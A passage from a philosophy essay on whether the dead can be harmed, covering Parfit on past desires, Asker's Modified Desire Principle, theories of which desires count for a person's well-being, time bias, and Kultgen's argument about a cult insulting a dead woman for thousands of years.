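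In 2011, Weijers tried to reduce this attachment by asking students in Wellington what a stranger called Boris should do. In one version, 45 of 93 thought Boris should connect to the machine. In another, which Weijers designed to remove status quo bias as well, 75 of 124 thought so. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. After later experiments, Weijers concluded that his least biased scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experiences matter.

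Many people also do not accept the scenario as described. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused the machine in Weijers's test of Nozick's scenario rejected some stipulation, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. In 2018, Guido Löhr found such failures of imagination in 46 percent of the philosophers who preferred reality and 39 percent of the non-philosophers who did, so philosophical training does not seem to help.

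Even if a large and stable majority preferred reality, that would not prove that reality is good for people in itself, just as the popularity of wealth does not prove that wealth is. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) therefore present the argument as an inference to the best explanation. The best explanation of most people's preference for reality may be that reality matters to them for its own sake. Attachment to the familiar is a competing explanation. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, suggests another, that people may be weighing different considerations against each other rather than judging what is good for them. A woman might refuse to enter an experience machine while believing she would be better off in it.

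Answers also depend on how general the question is. Weijers has found that people without philosophical training will confidently say whether an event they never experience can make their lives worse, and then often contradict themselves when he asks about an insult behind their backs. Heathwood's impression that most people deny posthumous harm likewise concerns a general question, and the same people might answer differently about a particular broken promise. The machine surveys are little help here, since nobody in the stories is dead. A more useful survey would describe a secret betrayal to two groups, telling one that it began a week before the victim's death and the other that it began a week after.

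### From the living to the dead

Someone can accept everything Nagel said about the betrayed man and still reject the second premise, because the betrayed man exists while his friends mock him. Sušnik (2020), in *Death as a fact of life*, gives this reply on behalf of Epicurus, and it restates the existence requirement. Fischer has asked why existence should matter to people who already agree that experience does not. Sušnik suggests that those who no longer exist have no interests, as Partridge also thought.

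Fischer's question is a good one, because the most obvious reason to think a victim must exist is that otherwise nobody could feel the harm. If a harm need not be felt, that reason is gone. Sušnik describes a girl who dies on a remote island. Her mother, who is elsewhere, has a fatal heart attack a few minutes later without ever hearing the news. If the girl's death was bad for her mother during those few minutes, it is strange to think it would not have been bad for her mother if she had died just before her daughter. But someone who finds this strange could instead conclude that the girl's death was not bad for her mother in either case.

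The businessman's case already includes an event after his death, since his firm goes bankrupt only then. Suppose his partner was honest throughout his lifetime and began stealing a week after the funeral. Then nobody robbed the businessman or deceived him about the firm while he was alive. If he spent his life building something he meant to last, the bankruptcy may still be bad for him, as the flood is for the campaigner. It is harder to see how his wife's affair could harm him if it began after he died, because she would be a widow with a new partner and would not have been unfaithful during their marriage. So the second premise is more plausible for some unfelt harms than for others, and someone can accept that secret infidelity harms a living husband without accepting that bankruptcy harms a dead one.

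### A person and a life

In *Me and My Life*, Kagan (1994) himself drew a different lesson from the businessman's case. He argued that being well off may differ from having one's life go well. As Sušnik explains, Kagan thought that a person is just a body and a mind, whereas a life is something like a sequence of events. Like Bernstein and Glannon, he thought that only changes in a person can make that person better or worse off, but he held that many other facts can make a life better or worse. The secret affair changed nothing in the businessman, so on this view he was well off even though his life was not going well.

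This distinction explains why the experience requirement can seem both obvious and obviously wrong. The requirement is roughly right about what harms a person, but wrong about what makes her life worse. The claim that the campaigner "had a worse life" because Venice flooded after her death is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that things went worse for her, or only that her life was a worse one.

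Sušnik takes the second reading. He argues that a life can be less worth choosing without being worse for the person who lives it. He imagines two architects. One is famous until a week after his death, when his bridge collapses and ruins his reputation. The other is unknown in his lifetime but becomes famous for his bridge after he dies. Sušnik believes most people would choose the second life, and that this shows how much they care about their lives, even beyond their own well-being. The choice is not a clean test, because a decent person might want to avoid designing a bridge that collapses, regardless of the effect on his reputation.

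In *Pulling Apart Well-Being at a Time and the Goodness of a Life*, King (2018) separates the same two things but argues that both are part of a person's own good. His example is Frances, a painter whose work is about poverty. In one possible life she spends a comfortable year with her parents after college, and in another she spends it exhausted by two badly paid jobs. The two lives are the same afterwards, and in both she produces excellent paintings and wins recognition. King thinks the harder life may be better for Frances as a whole because success after hardship suits what she values, even though she fares worse that year. If he is right, that supports Velleman's explanation of how the flood could be bad for the campaigner.

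Parfit meant the claim in the stronger sense. His appendix begins by asking what "would make this person's life go, for him, as well as possible", which he treated as the same question as what would be most in the person's interests. On Sušnik's reading, the flood could make the campaigner's life a worse one without giving anybody a harm-based reason to prevent it. One way to choose between the readings is to imagine a friend who cares about the campaigner but not about Venice. If it makes sense for this friend to hope, purely for the campaigner's sake, that the city outlasts her, then the flood would be worse for the campaigner herself, as well as making her life a worse one.

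More stories about undetected betrayal are unlikely to settle the matter, because hedonists can already explain our reactions to them. It would help more to know exactly what the businessman lost. If he lost a faithful marriage, he could lose it only while he was married. If he was harmed by not getting what he wanted, he could also be harmed after his death, provided that the wishes he had while alive still count.

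## Which desires count once the person is dead

By the time the businessman's firm goes bankrupt, he no longer wants it to survive, because he no longer wants anything. The same is true of Zed when his relatives bury him, and of the campaigner when Venice floods. A desire theorist who thinks these events were bad for them has to say that a desire can affect how well a life went even if the desire ended before the event that frustrated it. This is often hard to believe about the past desires of people who are still alive.

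The American philosopher Richard Brandt gave the best-known example in 1979. His six-year-old son wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster. Suppose that when he turns fifty, he has no wish to ride and spends the day at home. Brandt thought that anyone trying to make the son's whole life go well could disregard the childhood wish, and remarked that "we pay no attention to our own past desires". As Heathwood says, Brandt was not thinking about the dead. But if the son loses nothing by staying at home because his desire has ended, then it seems that Zed lost nothing when his relatives buried him, and that no dead person's desires would count.

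### Parfit on desires that have ended

Parfit discussed past desires in sections 59 to 61 of *Reasons and Persons*, as part of an argument against the Self-interest Theory. On that theory, each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself over his whole life, whenever the benefits come. If what is best for people is having their desires fulfilled, a Self-interest Theorist apparently must give his past desires as much weight as his present and future ones.

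Some past desires are easy to discount. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want this only if he still feels like swimming by then. Parfit called such a desire conditional on its own persistence. He thought many desires are like this when we expect to enjoy their fulfilment, because we will not enjoy it once the desire has gone. Living people can also have unconditional desires like those of the dead. In one of Parfit's examples, a stranger on a train tells him about her ambitions, and by the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed. He knows that this desire will not last, but he wants her to succeed even if he has stopped caring by then.

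The dead cannot act on their wishes, so Parfit changed the Venice case to make it about a living man. For fifty years this man works to save the city and makes regular payments to a Venice Preservation Fund. His two strongest desires are that Venice be saved and that he be one of its saviours. Then he develops a new passion and loses both desires. If stronger and longer-lasting desires count for more, his old desires may outweigh everything he will want in the few years he has left. The Self-interest Theorist may have to say that it would be irrational for him to stop paying, even though he no longer wants to continue and never will.

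Parfit said the theorist could reply that we can ignore desires we lost by changing our minds, in the narrow sense of revising a value judgement or an ideal. The theorist could add that when people die, their desires end "without a change of mind", which would explain why we should not ignore what they wanted when dying. Parfit found it plausible that we can usually ignore desires people lost by changing their minds. But he thought the reply incomplete, because people lose many desires without revising any judgement. Each of us can care strongly about only a few things, and our concern can move from one worthwhile thing to another.

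Parfit used an example from his own life. Between the ages of seven and twenty-four, he wanted most of all to be a poet. He knew that other careers might tempt him, but his desire was unconditional, in that he wanted to be a poet even if he later wanted something else. He lost the desire, though he never decided that poetry was less worthwhile than he had thought. If unconditional past desires count, he had a strong reason to write poems in middle age even though he had no desire to do so. He expected most of us to find this "hard to believe".

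According to Parfit, the theorist must either accept such reasons or admit that it matters when someone has a desire. Admitting this damages his position, because he then needs a new explanation of why we should give our future desires as much weight as our present ones.

### From past desires to the dead

Someone might use Parfit's discussion to argue against posthumous harm as follows:

1. We have no reason to fulfil desires that we no longer care about.
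2. The dead no longer care about any of their desires.
3. So it does not matter whether events after people's deaths fulfil their desires or frustrate them.

Luper suspects that many of Parfit's readers, including Vorobej in *Past desires* (1998), think Parfit is committed to something like this reasoning. If he is, it is hard to see how he could allow that the dead parent's failure was bad for the parent. Luper replies that the argument rests on an equivocation.

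The problem is probably the phrase "no longer care about", which can describe someone who has turned away from a desire or someone who has merely stopped having it. Parfit turned away from writing poetry, but Zed never turned away from the wish to be cremated. In *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires*, Asker (2024) says that Luper endorses a principle that excludes only desires people have abandoned, so Zed's wish still counts.

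The argument also moves from what a living person has reason to do to what is bad for a dead one. Parfit at forty may have had no reason to write poems, but his life could still have been worse because what he had most wanted for seventeen years never happened. Someone could accept the first premise, which is about reasons for acting, and still hold that unfulfilled past desires make a life worse.

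Philosophers disagree about whether fulfilling desires people no longer hold affects their well-being. Bruckner, in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being*, argues that it does. On his view, a woman who wants fame today and becomes famous tomorrow can benefit even if she stops wanting it overnight. In *Past Desires and Well-being*, a University of Oxford talk, the speaker argues that desire theories cannot count past desires about the present, even unconditional ones. Luper has doubts about Parfit's case for ignoring the past desires of the living. But most defenders of posthumous harm would like to agree with Brandt about the roller coaster, so they need a rule that discounts the son's wish but counts Zed's.

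### Rules for past desires

The simplest rule, which Heathwood calls Concurrentism, counts a desire only if the person still has it at the time the desire is about. If someone wants it to stay dry for tomorrow's match, rain during the match is bad for him only if he still wants it to be dry then. The rule gives Brandt's verdict about his son and explains that verdict better than its rivals do. But Zed had no desires on Friday, so the rule also implies that the burial did not harm him by frustrating his wish.

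Another rule depends on whether the person wanted something only on condition that they would still want it when the time came. If the boy wanted to ride at fifty only if he still felt like it, staying at home does not frustrate his desire. Zed's wish to be cremated had no such condition, so his relatives did frustrate it. This seems a fair way to distinguish the cases, but Heathwood imagines that the boy, when asked whether he wanted to ride at fifty even if he no longer felt like it by then, had answered with an emphatic yes. The rule then implies that staying at home is bad for him to some extent, even if it is better for him overall because he would hate the ride. Heathwood finds even that implausible.

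David Boonin, who defends posthumous harm in his 2019 book *Dead Wrong*, accepts this kind of result and tries to make it less strange. Asker explains Boonin's reply with the case of Chris, who for years wants to listen to rock music on his fiftieth birthday. A week beforehand his tastes start to change, and on the day he wants easy listening, which his friends play for him. Suppose his wish for rock was unconditional. Boonin says that the friends harm Chris in a whole-life sense, because they leave the desires he has over his whole life less fulfilled. They benefit him in a remaining-life sense, which counts only his desires from the birthday onwards. If we are reluctant to say that they harmed him, that may be because we are thinking only of the rest of his life. The dead have no remaining life, so an event after death can harm them only in the whole-life sense.

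Under a third rule, we ignore desires that people lost by changing their minds. This covers the determined child if he grew out of roller coasters, provided that we use "changing their minds" more broadly than Parfit did. In Parfit's narrow sense, he never changed his own mind about poetry, so the rule would not help with his own example. Zed did not change his mind in either sense. But suppose, as Heathwood does, that Brandt's son lost his wish because he hit his head. It still seems that we can ignore the wish when he is fifty, but he never reconsidered it, so the rule does not exclude it, just as it does not exclude Zed's.

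### Asker's proposal

Asker recommends revising the principle behind the usual defence of posthumous harm. The original, which Asker calls the Desire Principle, is that an event harms a person if the person wants something to be true and the event makes it false. The Modified Desire Principle adds a condition. An event harms a person if:

1. the person wants something to be true;
2. the event makes it false; and
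3. the person will not abandon the desire before the time of its object, which is the time when the thing wanted is supposed to happen.

A person abandons a desire by changing their mind, consciously or unconsciously, which includes replacing the desire with another. Losing a desire through death or sudden cognitive impairment does not count as abandoning it. Asker also assumes the comparative account of harm, which adds the implicit condition that the person would have got what they wanted if the event had not occurred.

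The principle is for people who are unsatisfied with Boonin's reply and think Chris's friends did not harm him in any sense, since he had changed his mind. Asker supports their view with the case of Andy, who wants exactly one poem recited at his eightieth birthday party. He first chooses Maya Angelou's "Still I Rise" but, after careful thought, decides he wants her "On Aging" instead. Both desires are unconditional. A few days before the party, a stroke leaves him unable to have desires about anything as complex as poetry, and his family recites "On Aging".

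Suppose that fulfilling either desire is worth 5 units and frustrating it is worth minus 5. If both desires count, "On Aging" brings Andy a net 0, as would "Still I Rise", so his desires give the family no reason to prefer the poem he finally chose. If the desire he replaced does not count, "On Aging" is worth 5 to him and "Still I Rise" minus 5, which is much closer to what most people would say. Boonin's distinction does not help, because neither poem affects the desires Andy has from the party onwards. Asker makes the same point about Alex, who wants a poem at his funeral and changes his choice before he dies.

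Asker also compares desires with promises and wills. If an artist tells a friend that he need not display her work after all, his promise to display it no longer binds him, even if he promised to do it no matter what. A new will similarly replaces an old one. Parfit's example of a young Russian socialist may seem to show otherwise. The Russian makes his wife promise that she will not let him keep the land he is due to inherit, and years later, having lost his ideals, he asks her to let him keep it. Many people think she should refuse. Asker answers that they think so because giving the land to the poor is a good thing. If he had first made her promise to stop him giving the land away and had later become generous, few would think that she should hold him to it. These comparisons help the defender of posthumous harm, since a man who dies after obtaining a promise has not released anyone from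 it.

Boonin rejected this kind of principle as ad hoc, because he saw no reason why abandoning a desire should affect well-being differently from losing it involuntarily. Douglas Portmore had already made two other objections. First, suppose Alex keeps switching between the two poems and happens to die while favouring "On Aging". It seems arbitrary that this desire should count when he would have switched again a day later. Second, suppose someone works towards a goal for decades and then drops it in a sudden infatuation with something else. It is odd that the infatuation should make the decades of work irrelevant.

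Asker replies that the principle gives only a sufficient condition for harm, so it does not imply that frustrating an abandoned desire is harmless. Asker suggests adding a fourth condition, that the desire is long-standing and stable, so that frustrating a dead person's last desire does not count as harm if the desire was a passing one. The principle can leave other cases undecided because Asker aims only to show that some posthumous harms exist.

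This is enough for Asker's limited purpose, but it does not explain Brandt's example. The argument from Andy supports the claim that abandoned desires do not count, but the reply to Portmore works because the principle does not include that claim. The principle therefore does not settle whether the son is harmed if he grew out of roller coasters. It also does not settle the case of the blow to the head, which is not a way of abandoning a desire.

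The table compares the rules, assuming that the boy's wish to ride was unconditional. If he wanted to ride only if he would still want to when the time came, none of the rules implies that he is harmed.

| Rule | Son grew out of his wish | Son lost his wish through a blow to the head | Zed's relatives bury him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only desires still held at the time | No harm | No harm | No harm |
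| Count all unconditional desires | Harm | Harm | Harm |
| Ignore desires lost by a change of mind | No harm | Harm | Harm |
| Modified Desire Principle | No verdict | Harm | Harm |
| The same, for long-standing and stable desires only | No verdict | No verdict, if the wish was a childish whim | Harm, if he had long wanted cremation |

No rule in the table gives Brandt's verdict in both versions of his example and also implies that the burial harmed Zed. Yet an injury also took away Andy's desire, and his desire still seems to count. Perhaps the difference is that Brandt's son, at fifty, can consider roller coasters for himself and doesn't want to ride one, whereas Andy can no longer consider poems at all. This suggests that a past desire lapses if, at the relevant time, the person can form a view of the matter and no longer wants the thing. Zed never reached such a time, so his wish would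 not lapse.

Such a rule would fit all these cases, and there is another reason to accept it. An adult seems to have more authority over his own life than the child he once was, and a dead man has no later self to overrule him. But authority may be the wrong basis for the rule. It explains why nobody should push Brandt's son onto the roller coaster, but less clearly why he has lost nothing by staying off it. Heathwood considers the alternative that the son has lost something, but that everyone is permitted to ignore the loss because it is in the past.

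### Which desires are about one's own life

A rule about time is not enough to settle which desires count, since a dying woman's unconditional desires may include one for a sick stranger's recovery. Desire theorists usually exclude that desire by counting only desires about the person's own life. Portmore's first objection to the standard account of posthumous harm targets this restriction. He thinks nobody has plausibly explained which desires are about a person's own life in a way that includes desires for things like posthumous prestige.

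The restriction that is easiest to state excludes all desires once the person is dead. Overvold (1980) proposed it in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice* to solve a problem about the living. Suppose that a person's self-interest consists in whatever he would most want to do if he knew all the facts. A man who knowingly ruins himself to help others, because that is what he most wants, then acts in his own interest and sacrifices nothing. Overvold made room for self-sacrifice by counting only desires for outcomes that cannot obtain when the person does not exist. The man's desire that others flourish does not count, so what he most wants can differ from what is best for him.

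Overvold described the outcomes that count as those in which the person is "an essential constituent". That description does not exclude the dead as clearly as his official condition does. Nothing could be Zed's remains if Zed had never lived, so in one sense his cremation essentially involves him. The official condition rules out his desire for cremation because his relatives can cremate him on a day when he does not exist. Overvold did not obviously need this restriction on time to make room for self-sacrifice. He could have required only that the outcome involve the person's existence at some time, and the benefactor's desire that others flourish would still not count.

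The looser condition would include the desire about cremation, but it would also include many other desires. For example, nobody could be Zed's great-granddaughter if he had never existed, so his wish that a great-granddaughter of his become a dentist would count as a desire about his own life.

Overvold's strict condition also admits too much. Barrett (2025) points out in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* that people can do their duty only while they exist. A desire to do one's duty therefore meets the condition, and fulfilling it counts as good for the person even if he loses everything as a result, which is the kind of case Overvold wanted to get right.

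Barrett's solution is to ask for whose sake the person wants something. A father may want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own. In both cases the same person wants the same thing, perhaps just as strongly, so Barrett concludes that desires can also differ in their "targets", the people for whose sake we have them. On this view, something is good for us to the extent that we want it for our own sake. Someone who wants a stranger to recover normally wants it for the stranger's sake, so the recovery does not benefit the person who wanted it. Parents can want their children to flourish both for the children's sake and for their own, so Barrett's view makes better sense of the exile whose child dies in an avalanche than Parfit's restriction does.

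The proposal gives a reasonable answer to Portmore's question about prestige, since people who hope that posterity will admire them usually want this for their own sake. It also distinguishes between people who want the same thing for different reasons. Zed may have wanted cremation for his own sake, because he hated the thought of a grave, or he may have wanted to spare his relatives the trouble of looking after one. Burying him could be bad for him only if he wanted cremation at least partly for his own sake. Barrett does not define wanting something for one's own sake, and thinks it may be a basic fact of psychology that needs no definition. Readers who hoped the restriction would explain what makes a wish count as being about one's own life may feel that he has only renamed the idea.

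Barrett's view about scope does not settle whether the dead can benefit. He considers a man who wants his friends to visit his grave, and says his view neither implies nor rules out that their visits would be good for the man. He is inclined to think they would not, because he thinks even a desire about the right thing has to exist when it is fulfilled.

### Aims and sacrifices

Others restrict the theory to people's goals. Portmore (2007), in *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*, distinguishes goals from mere desires. Someone who would like to be rich but has no plans to become rich has only a desire. He has a goal only if he intends to become rich through his own efforts, and he achieves it only if those efforts help to make him rich. If his company goes bankrupt and a rich uncle then leaves him millions, he is rich but has not achieved his goal. T. M. Scanlon and Simon Keller hold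 that achieving goals can be good for people apart from the value of what they get, though Scanlon counts only rational goals.

The campaigner had a goal in this sense. Zed is closer to the borderline, because telling his relatives what he wanted took some effort, but not much. Portmore argues that an achievement contributes more to people's well-being the more they have invested in it. If so, burying Zed deprived him of very little. The poet who confided her wish only to her diary may not have had a goal about the reprinting of her early work at all. She spent thirty years trying to become a better poet, but reprinting the early poems would not undo that.

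Portmore uses "investment" to mean sacrifice rather than effort. Two athletes, Fred and Greg, train equally hard for the Olympics. Fred enjoys training more than anything else, while Greg dislikes it and misses his family. Greg seems to have more to lose by failing, because he would have given up so much for nothing. Portmore thinks it is good in itself for a person when something they wanted redeems their sacrifices, meaning that it makes the sacrifices worthwhile by the person's own standards.

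Portmore's example of an unredeemed sacrifice comes very close to posthumous harm. Dr Smith neglects her family and gives up professional recognition to find a cure for Alzheimer's disease. She finds one, but has a heart attack on the way to publish it. A stranger who objects to her use of fetal stem cells destroys her only records, and she dies a few days later without having cured anyone. Portmore calls this a terrible misfortune for her. Suppose the stranger had instead kept the records for two weeks and burned them after her funeral. Her sacrifices would have achieved just as little, so anyone who thinks that destroying the records was bad for her only if it happened before she died has to explain why the timing matters.

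Portmore sets a limit on this kind of good. Redeeming a sacrifice can make up for what the person gave up, but it cannot turn the sacrifice into a gain, since otherwise people would have reason to make sacrifices just to redeem them. In the Venice case, the flood can be worse for the campaigner on this ground by no more than the value to her of what she gave up. A woman who loved every minute of the work and would have chosen nothing else would lose nothing in this way, though she might still lose an achievement.

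Portmore's other objection to the standard account is that even desires about one's own life should count only if they are future-independent. Roughly, their fulfilment must not depend on what happens after the time at which the person has them. This restriction would exclude Zed's wish and deal with the roller coaster case. The living would lose less than we might expect, because a man who wants on Monday to be healthy on Friday will usually still want to be healthy on Friday. But the restriction makes the campaigner's wish that her work not be in vain depend on timing. A flood the day before she dies would frustrate a wish about what she has already done, while a flood the day after would frustrate no wish that counts, because she would no longer have that wish and her earlier ones depended on the future. The restriction therefore brings back the puzzle about the exile in the coma, whose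 loss seemed to depend on a difference of a few days.

*Dead and Gone*, a 2011 article in *Utilitas*, offers desire theorists a gentler way to deny posthumous harm. It defends the view that a person's desire to succeed was already satisfied or frustrated before death, and that later events only reveal which. This suits the parent whose children fail because of how he raised them, since he made his mistakes before he died. It is much harder to apply to the flood. When the campaigner died, her defences may have been as good as anyone could have built, and she may have done nothing that doomed the city.

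### Which answers allow posthumous harm

Concurrentism implies that frustrated desires can't harm the dead, whichever desires we take to be about a person's own life. Overvold's restriction implies this too, even if we count desires that have ended. Frustrated desires can harm the dead only if desires can still count after death has ended them and some of the relevant desires are about later events. One view that meets both conditions counts the desires people never gave up, but only those for what they wanted for their own sake. Another counts the aims people never gave up. Both views include the campaigner's failure and exclude the stranger's recovery. They can give different results for Zed, who may have cared a great deal about cremation but done almost nothing to secure it.

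Suppose, finally, that the campaigner loses interest in Venice at eighty, after fifty years of work, and takes up astronomy. She dies at eighty-five, and the flood comes a year later. If every unconditional desire counts, the flood is bad for her. If desires lapse when people abandon them, the flood is not bad for her, but it would be bad for a colleague who had done the same work and never lost interest. Appealing to aims instead does not avoid the problem, because people abandon those too. In a note, Portmore asks about someone who has sacrificed a great deal for a goal and is close to achieving it, but no longer cares, and he leaves the question open. Some readers will think that the waste of fifty years is bad for the campaigner, however she came to feel about them. Her desires at the end of her life cannot explain this, and these readers may already believe that achievement is good for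 people whether or not they still want it.

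## How much the interests of the dead would count

Suppose the flood would be bad for the campaigner, either because it would frustrate her wishes or because it would undo what she had achieved. An engineer who can either close the barrier or rescue a stranded family, but not both, still needs to know how bad the flood would be for her.

In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle held that the fortunes of descendants and friends make some difference to the dead, because he found it "too opposed to friendship" to deny this. But he concluded that the effect must be "weak and almost negligible", and that it could neither make a happy person unhappy nor an unhappy person happy. He was discussing other people's fortunes. It is easier to believe that a dead woman is hardly affected by the bankruptcy of a great-grandson born after her death than that she is hardly affected by the ruin of her own life's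 work.

Van Gogh's fame gives some support to Aristotle's view. As Kultgen reports, Ben Bramble argues that if events after death could benefit people, Van Gogh's enormous success would mean that his life was not so unfortunate, when it clearly was unfortunate. Bramble concludes that there are no posthumous benefits. Someone who agrees with Aristotle could say instead that such benefits exist but are small, though Bramble could not think of a principled reason why they should always be small. Kultgen mentions another possible reply, that Van Gogh may have wanted success only during his lifetime, in which case we can learn little from his later fame about people who worked for posterity.

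### Harms that lie in the past

On the antemortem view, burying Zed harms him during the years when he wanted to be cremated. Heathwood points out that such a harm might be real and still not matter to anyone deciding what to do. The reasoning goes like this:

1. If burying Zed harms him, it harms him while he is alive.
2. By the time his relatives decide what to do, his life is over, so the harm would lie in the past.
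3. Past harms have no bearing on what anyone now has reason to do.
4. So the harm to Zed gives his relatives no reason not to bury him.

We usually disregard past harms because we can no longer prevent them, but one of Parfit's cases suggests that we also disregard them for another reason. Without that other reason, the third step may look confused, because Zed's relatives can still determine whether he suffered this harm.

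In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagined waking up in hospital, unable to remember whether he has had his operation. The surgery is safe but extremely painful. Patients can't have anaesthetics because they have to cooperate with the surgeon, but afterwards a drug makes them forget the operation. The nurse knows that he either had ten hours of surgery yesterday or will have one hour later today, but not which. Parfit would much prefer to have had the ten hours, even though his life would then contain nine more hours of agony. Most people seem to share this bias towards the future. In a second version without the drug, he would rather have suffered for five hours yesterday than for two hours yesterday with one more to come.

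Parfit denied that we have this preference only because the past is beyond our control. Prisoners who know they will be tortured later today can't prevent it, but they don't regard it as they would if it were already over. Heathwood adds that if the patient could make it true that he had the longer operation yesterday, he should. If so, someone might be able to prevent a past harm and still have no reason to.

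The argument depends on the antemortem view, because the harm to Zed must already be in the past when his relatives decide on Thursday. If the harm occurs on Friday, when they bury him, it is still in the future on Thursday, and if it occurs at no time, it is never in the past.

### Whether other people should share the bias

Even if Zed could reasonably disregard his own past harms, his relatives might not be entitled to. Parfit imagined being an exile who hears that his mother faces months of terrible pain before she dies. The next day he learns that she has already suffered and died. He thought he would be only slightly less distressed, although he was completely indifferent to his own past suffering.

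People's attitudes to the living are more mixed. Hare (2013), in *Time*, imagines that his daughter was due to have her wisdom teeth out, either on Wednesday with a weak anaesthetic or on Thursday with a stronger one. If he is visiting her on Thursday morning and finds her asleep, he hopes she had the more painful operation the day before. If she is at a remote retreat and he won't hear from her for two months, he hopes for the less painful operation, even though it is still to come. Zed's relatives seem more like the distant father, since they will never speak to Zed again.

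But it may not be reasonable to switch between these attitudes. In *A puzzle about other-directed time-bias*, Hare (2008) argues that we can't rationally be too selective about when we are biased on other people's behalf. In *Time Bias and Altruism*, Sung follows him in arguing that our concern for others should reflect the biases people have about their own lives.

Many people seem to have the bias on behalf of others. *Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Bias Toward the Future* describes an online experiment with 813 participants, some of whom read about Freddie, an astronaut whose food dispenser will serve him a meal he hates once during a ten-year voyage. Most participants who considered Freddie's pleasant or unpleasant meals preferred the pleasant ones to be in his future and the unpleasant ones in his past. This counts against the common assumption that we are neutral about the timing of other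 people's pleasures and pains. But Freddie is alive and will presumably be glad once the bad meal is over. Parfit thought that we care less about a living mother's past ordeal partly because she no longer minds it. Neither a dead mother nor Zed has such an attitude for us to share.

The bias may also be reasonable only for experiences such as pain. In another of Hare's cases, he is away for the week and knows that his wife plans to be unfaithful before he returns. He finds that he doesn't care whether it has already happened. Parfit similarly thought that the bias does not extend to events that make us proud or ashamed. If the campaigner had lived to see Venice flooded, she would have taken little comfort from the failure being in the past.

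The experiment complicates this reply too. Some participants imagined someone on Earth releasing embarrassing photographs of an astronaut who could never return or communicate with home. Some of them preferred the release to be in the past, and others did not. So Hare's reaction is not universal, though a survey can't show which reaction is reasonable. *Future-Bias and Practical Reason* defends the broader view that the bias is irrational even for pain. If that is right, the argument against giving weight to Zed's burial fails at its third step.

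Heathwood also suggests that past harms may matter less than future ones but still matter. Parfit would have resisted defending this by appeal to the mere passage of time, because he thought that a past pain is completely past, so the passage of time can't justify caring about it a little. But even without that defence, someone could find it plausible that past harms keep some of their weight. If they keep a tenth of it, Zed's loss of 10 units counts as a loss of 1 in his relatives' decision.

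If past harms count for something, anyone who relies on their timing to explain Brandt's example must accept that Brandt's son would have some reason to ride the roller coaster at fifty. A desire theorist can avoid this conclusion if they have another reason to discount desires that people have given up.

### Rosa and the cult

Kultgen's argument for the no-harm view is based on the idea that there may be a great many posthumous harms, however small each one is. His main example is Rosa, who achieves all her goals and dies contented at a hundred. Her only wish about what happens after her death is a weak one, that people say only positive things whenever they speak of her. Almost everyone soon forgets her, except some neighbours who believe that she was the Antichrist. They start a cult whose members meet every day to speak ill of her, and it lasts for thousands of years.

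Kultgen assumes that harms add up, and that a life is not worth living if its overall well-being is negative enough. Suppose Rosa's life contained 1,000 units of well-being, 10 for each year, and each daily meeting of the cult lowers her well-being by only a hundredth of a unit. Her total then drops by 3.65 units a year and falls below zero after about 274 years. Enough further meetings would make it true that her wonderful life was not worth living. Kultgen calls this result Posthumous Repugnancy, after Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, and finds it unacceptable. The result is stranger on the antemortem view, which implies that Rosa's life stops being worth living as soon as she forms the wish.

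Kultgen supports his verdict with two further judgements. Someone a few hours from death after a marvellous life could not reasonably fear that minor events after the funeral would make that life not worth living. And if Rosa learned about the cult at thirty, she could not reasonably give up seventy excellent years by killing herself to avoid the insults.

Kultgen's sum concerns only one life, but the same figures lead to a problem when we compare the dead with the living. Suppose a doctor can either prevent a stroke that would harm a living woman by 200 units, as much as losing twenty good years, or persuade the cult to disband 55 years early. This would prevent 20,075 meetings, which would together harm Rosa by 200.75 units. If the doctor should prevent as much harm as possible, she should let the woman have the stroke. Almost nobody would accept that. Counting past harms at a tenth of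 their weight doesn't solve the problem, because the same conclusion would follow if the doctor could shorten the cult's existence by 550 years instead of 55.

Part of the difficulty concerns unfelt harm in general. Kultgen also describes a travelling salesperson whom an old schoolmate secretly slanders in every new region for thirty years. At one slander a day and the same rate of loss, the salesperson loses about 110 units, or eleven good years, which seems too much. But people can slander someone only so many times during that person's life, and there is no such limit after death.

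### Replies to Kultgen

One could accept that Rosa's life was not worth living, as some philosophers accept Parfit's original Repugnant Conclusion. Kultgen answers that those philosophers accept Parfit's conclusion because rejecting it would mean giving up principles that look obviously true, such as that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. To avoid the conclusion about Rosa, we need only give up the idea that people can be harmed after they die, which is controversial anyway.

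Or perhaps the first insult frustrated Rosa's wish completely, so the later ones did her no further harm. Kultgen replies with the example of Michael and Dwight, who equally want their partners to be faithful. Michael's partner secretly kisses someone once, and Dwight's has a secret affair for years. If such things can harm people who never find out, Dwight surely suffers the greater harm.

Another possibility is that no number of posthumous harms can outweigh any harm or benefit during life. That would save Rosa and the stroke victim, but it would make posthumous harm trivial. As Kultgen notes, an executor could then ignore a will to spare himself the slight inconvenience of signing the papers. Saying that the two sorts of harm cannot be compared does not help either, because Rosa's posthumous harms would still accumulate and the doctor would have no guidance.

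A more promising idea is that posthumous harms shrink over time. Dees (2019), in the bioethics article *Primum Non Nocere Mortuis*, suggests that if a woman's company fails long after her death, the failure may make her life only minutely worse, because by then the company is merely continuous with the one she created. Suppose that the harm to Rosa from the cult's insults shrinks by 1 percent each year. The yearly losses of 3.65, 3.61, 3.58 and so on then add up to no more than 365 units, however long the cult lasts, and her total never falls below 635.

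Kultgen objects that two identical insults would then harm Rosa to different degrees just because one came earlier in the series. A fixed maximum would be odder still, since one insult would harm her and the next, identical one would not. Dees's explanation works for companies, which change, but not for Rosa's wish, which covers the thousandth year as much as the first.

It may be better to give up the addition. On the global form of the Success Theory, only Rosa's preferences about her life as a whole count, and she would presumably prefer a hundred excellent years followed by endless insults to dying at thirty without the insults. The global form would then give us no reason to say that her life was not worth living. Kultgen's judgement about suicide therefore supports the global form at least as well as it supports denying posthumous harm. On this reply, the harm is limited by how much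 Rosa cares about the insults compared with everything else in her life, and the same limit would apply to the salesperson. But the reply needs a clearer account of global preferences than Parfit gave. It also gives the doctor no way to compare Rosa's loss with the stroke victim's.

### Compensating the dead

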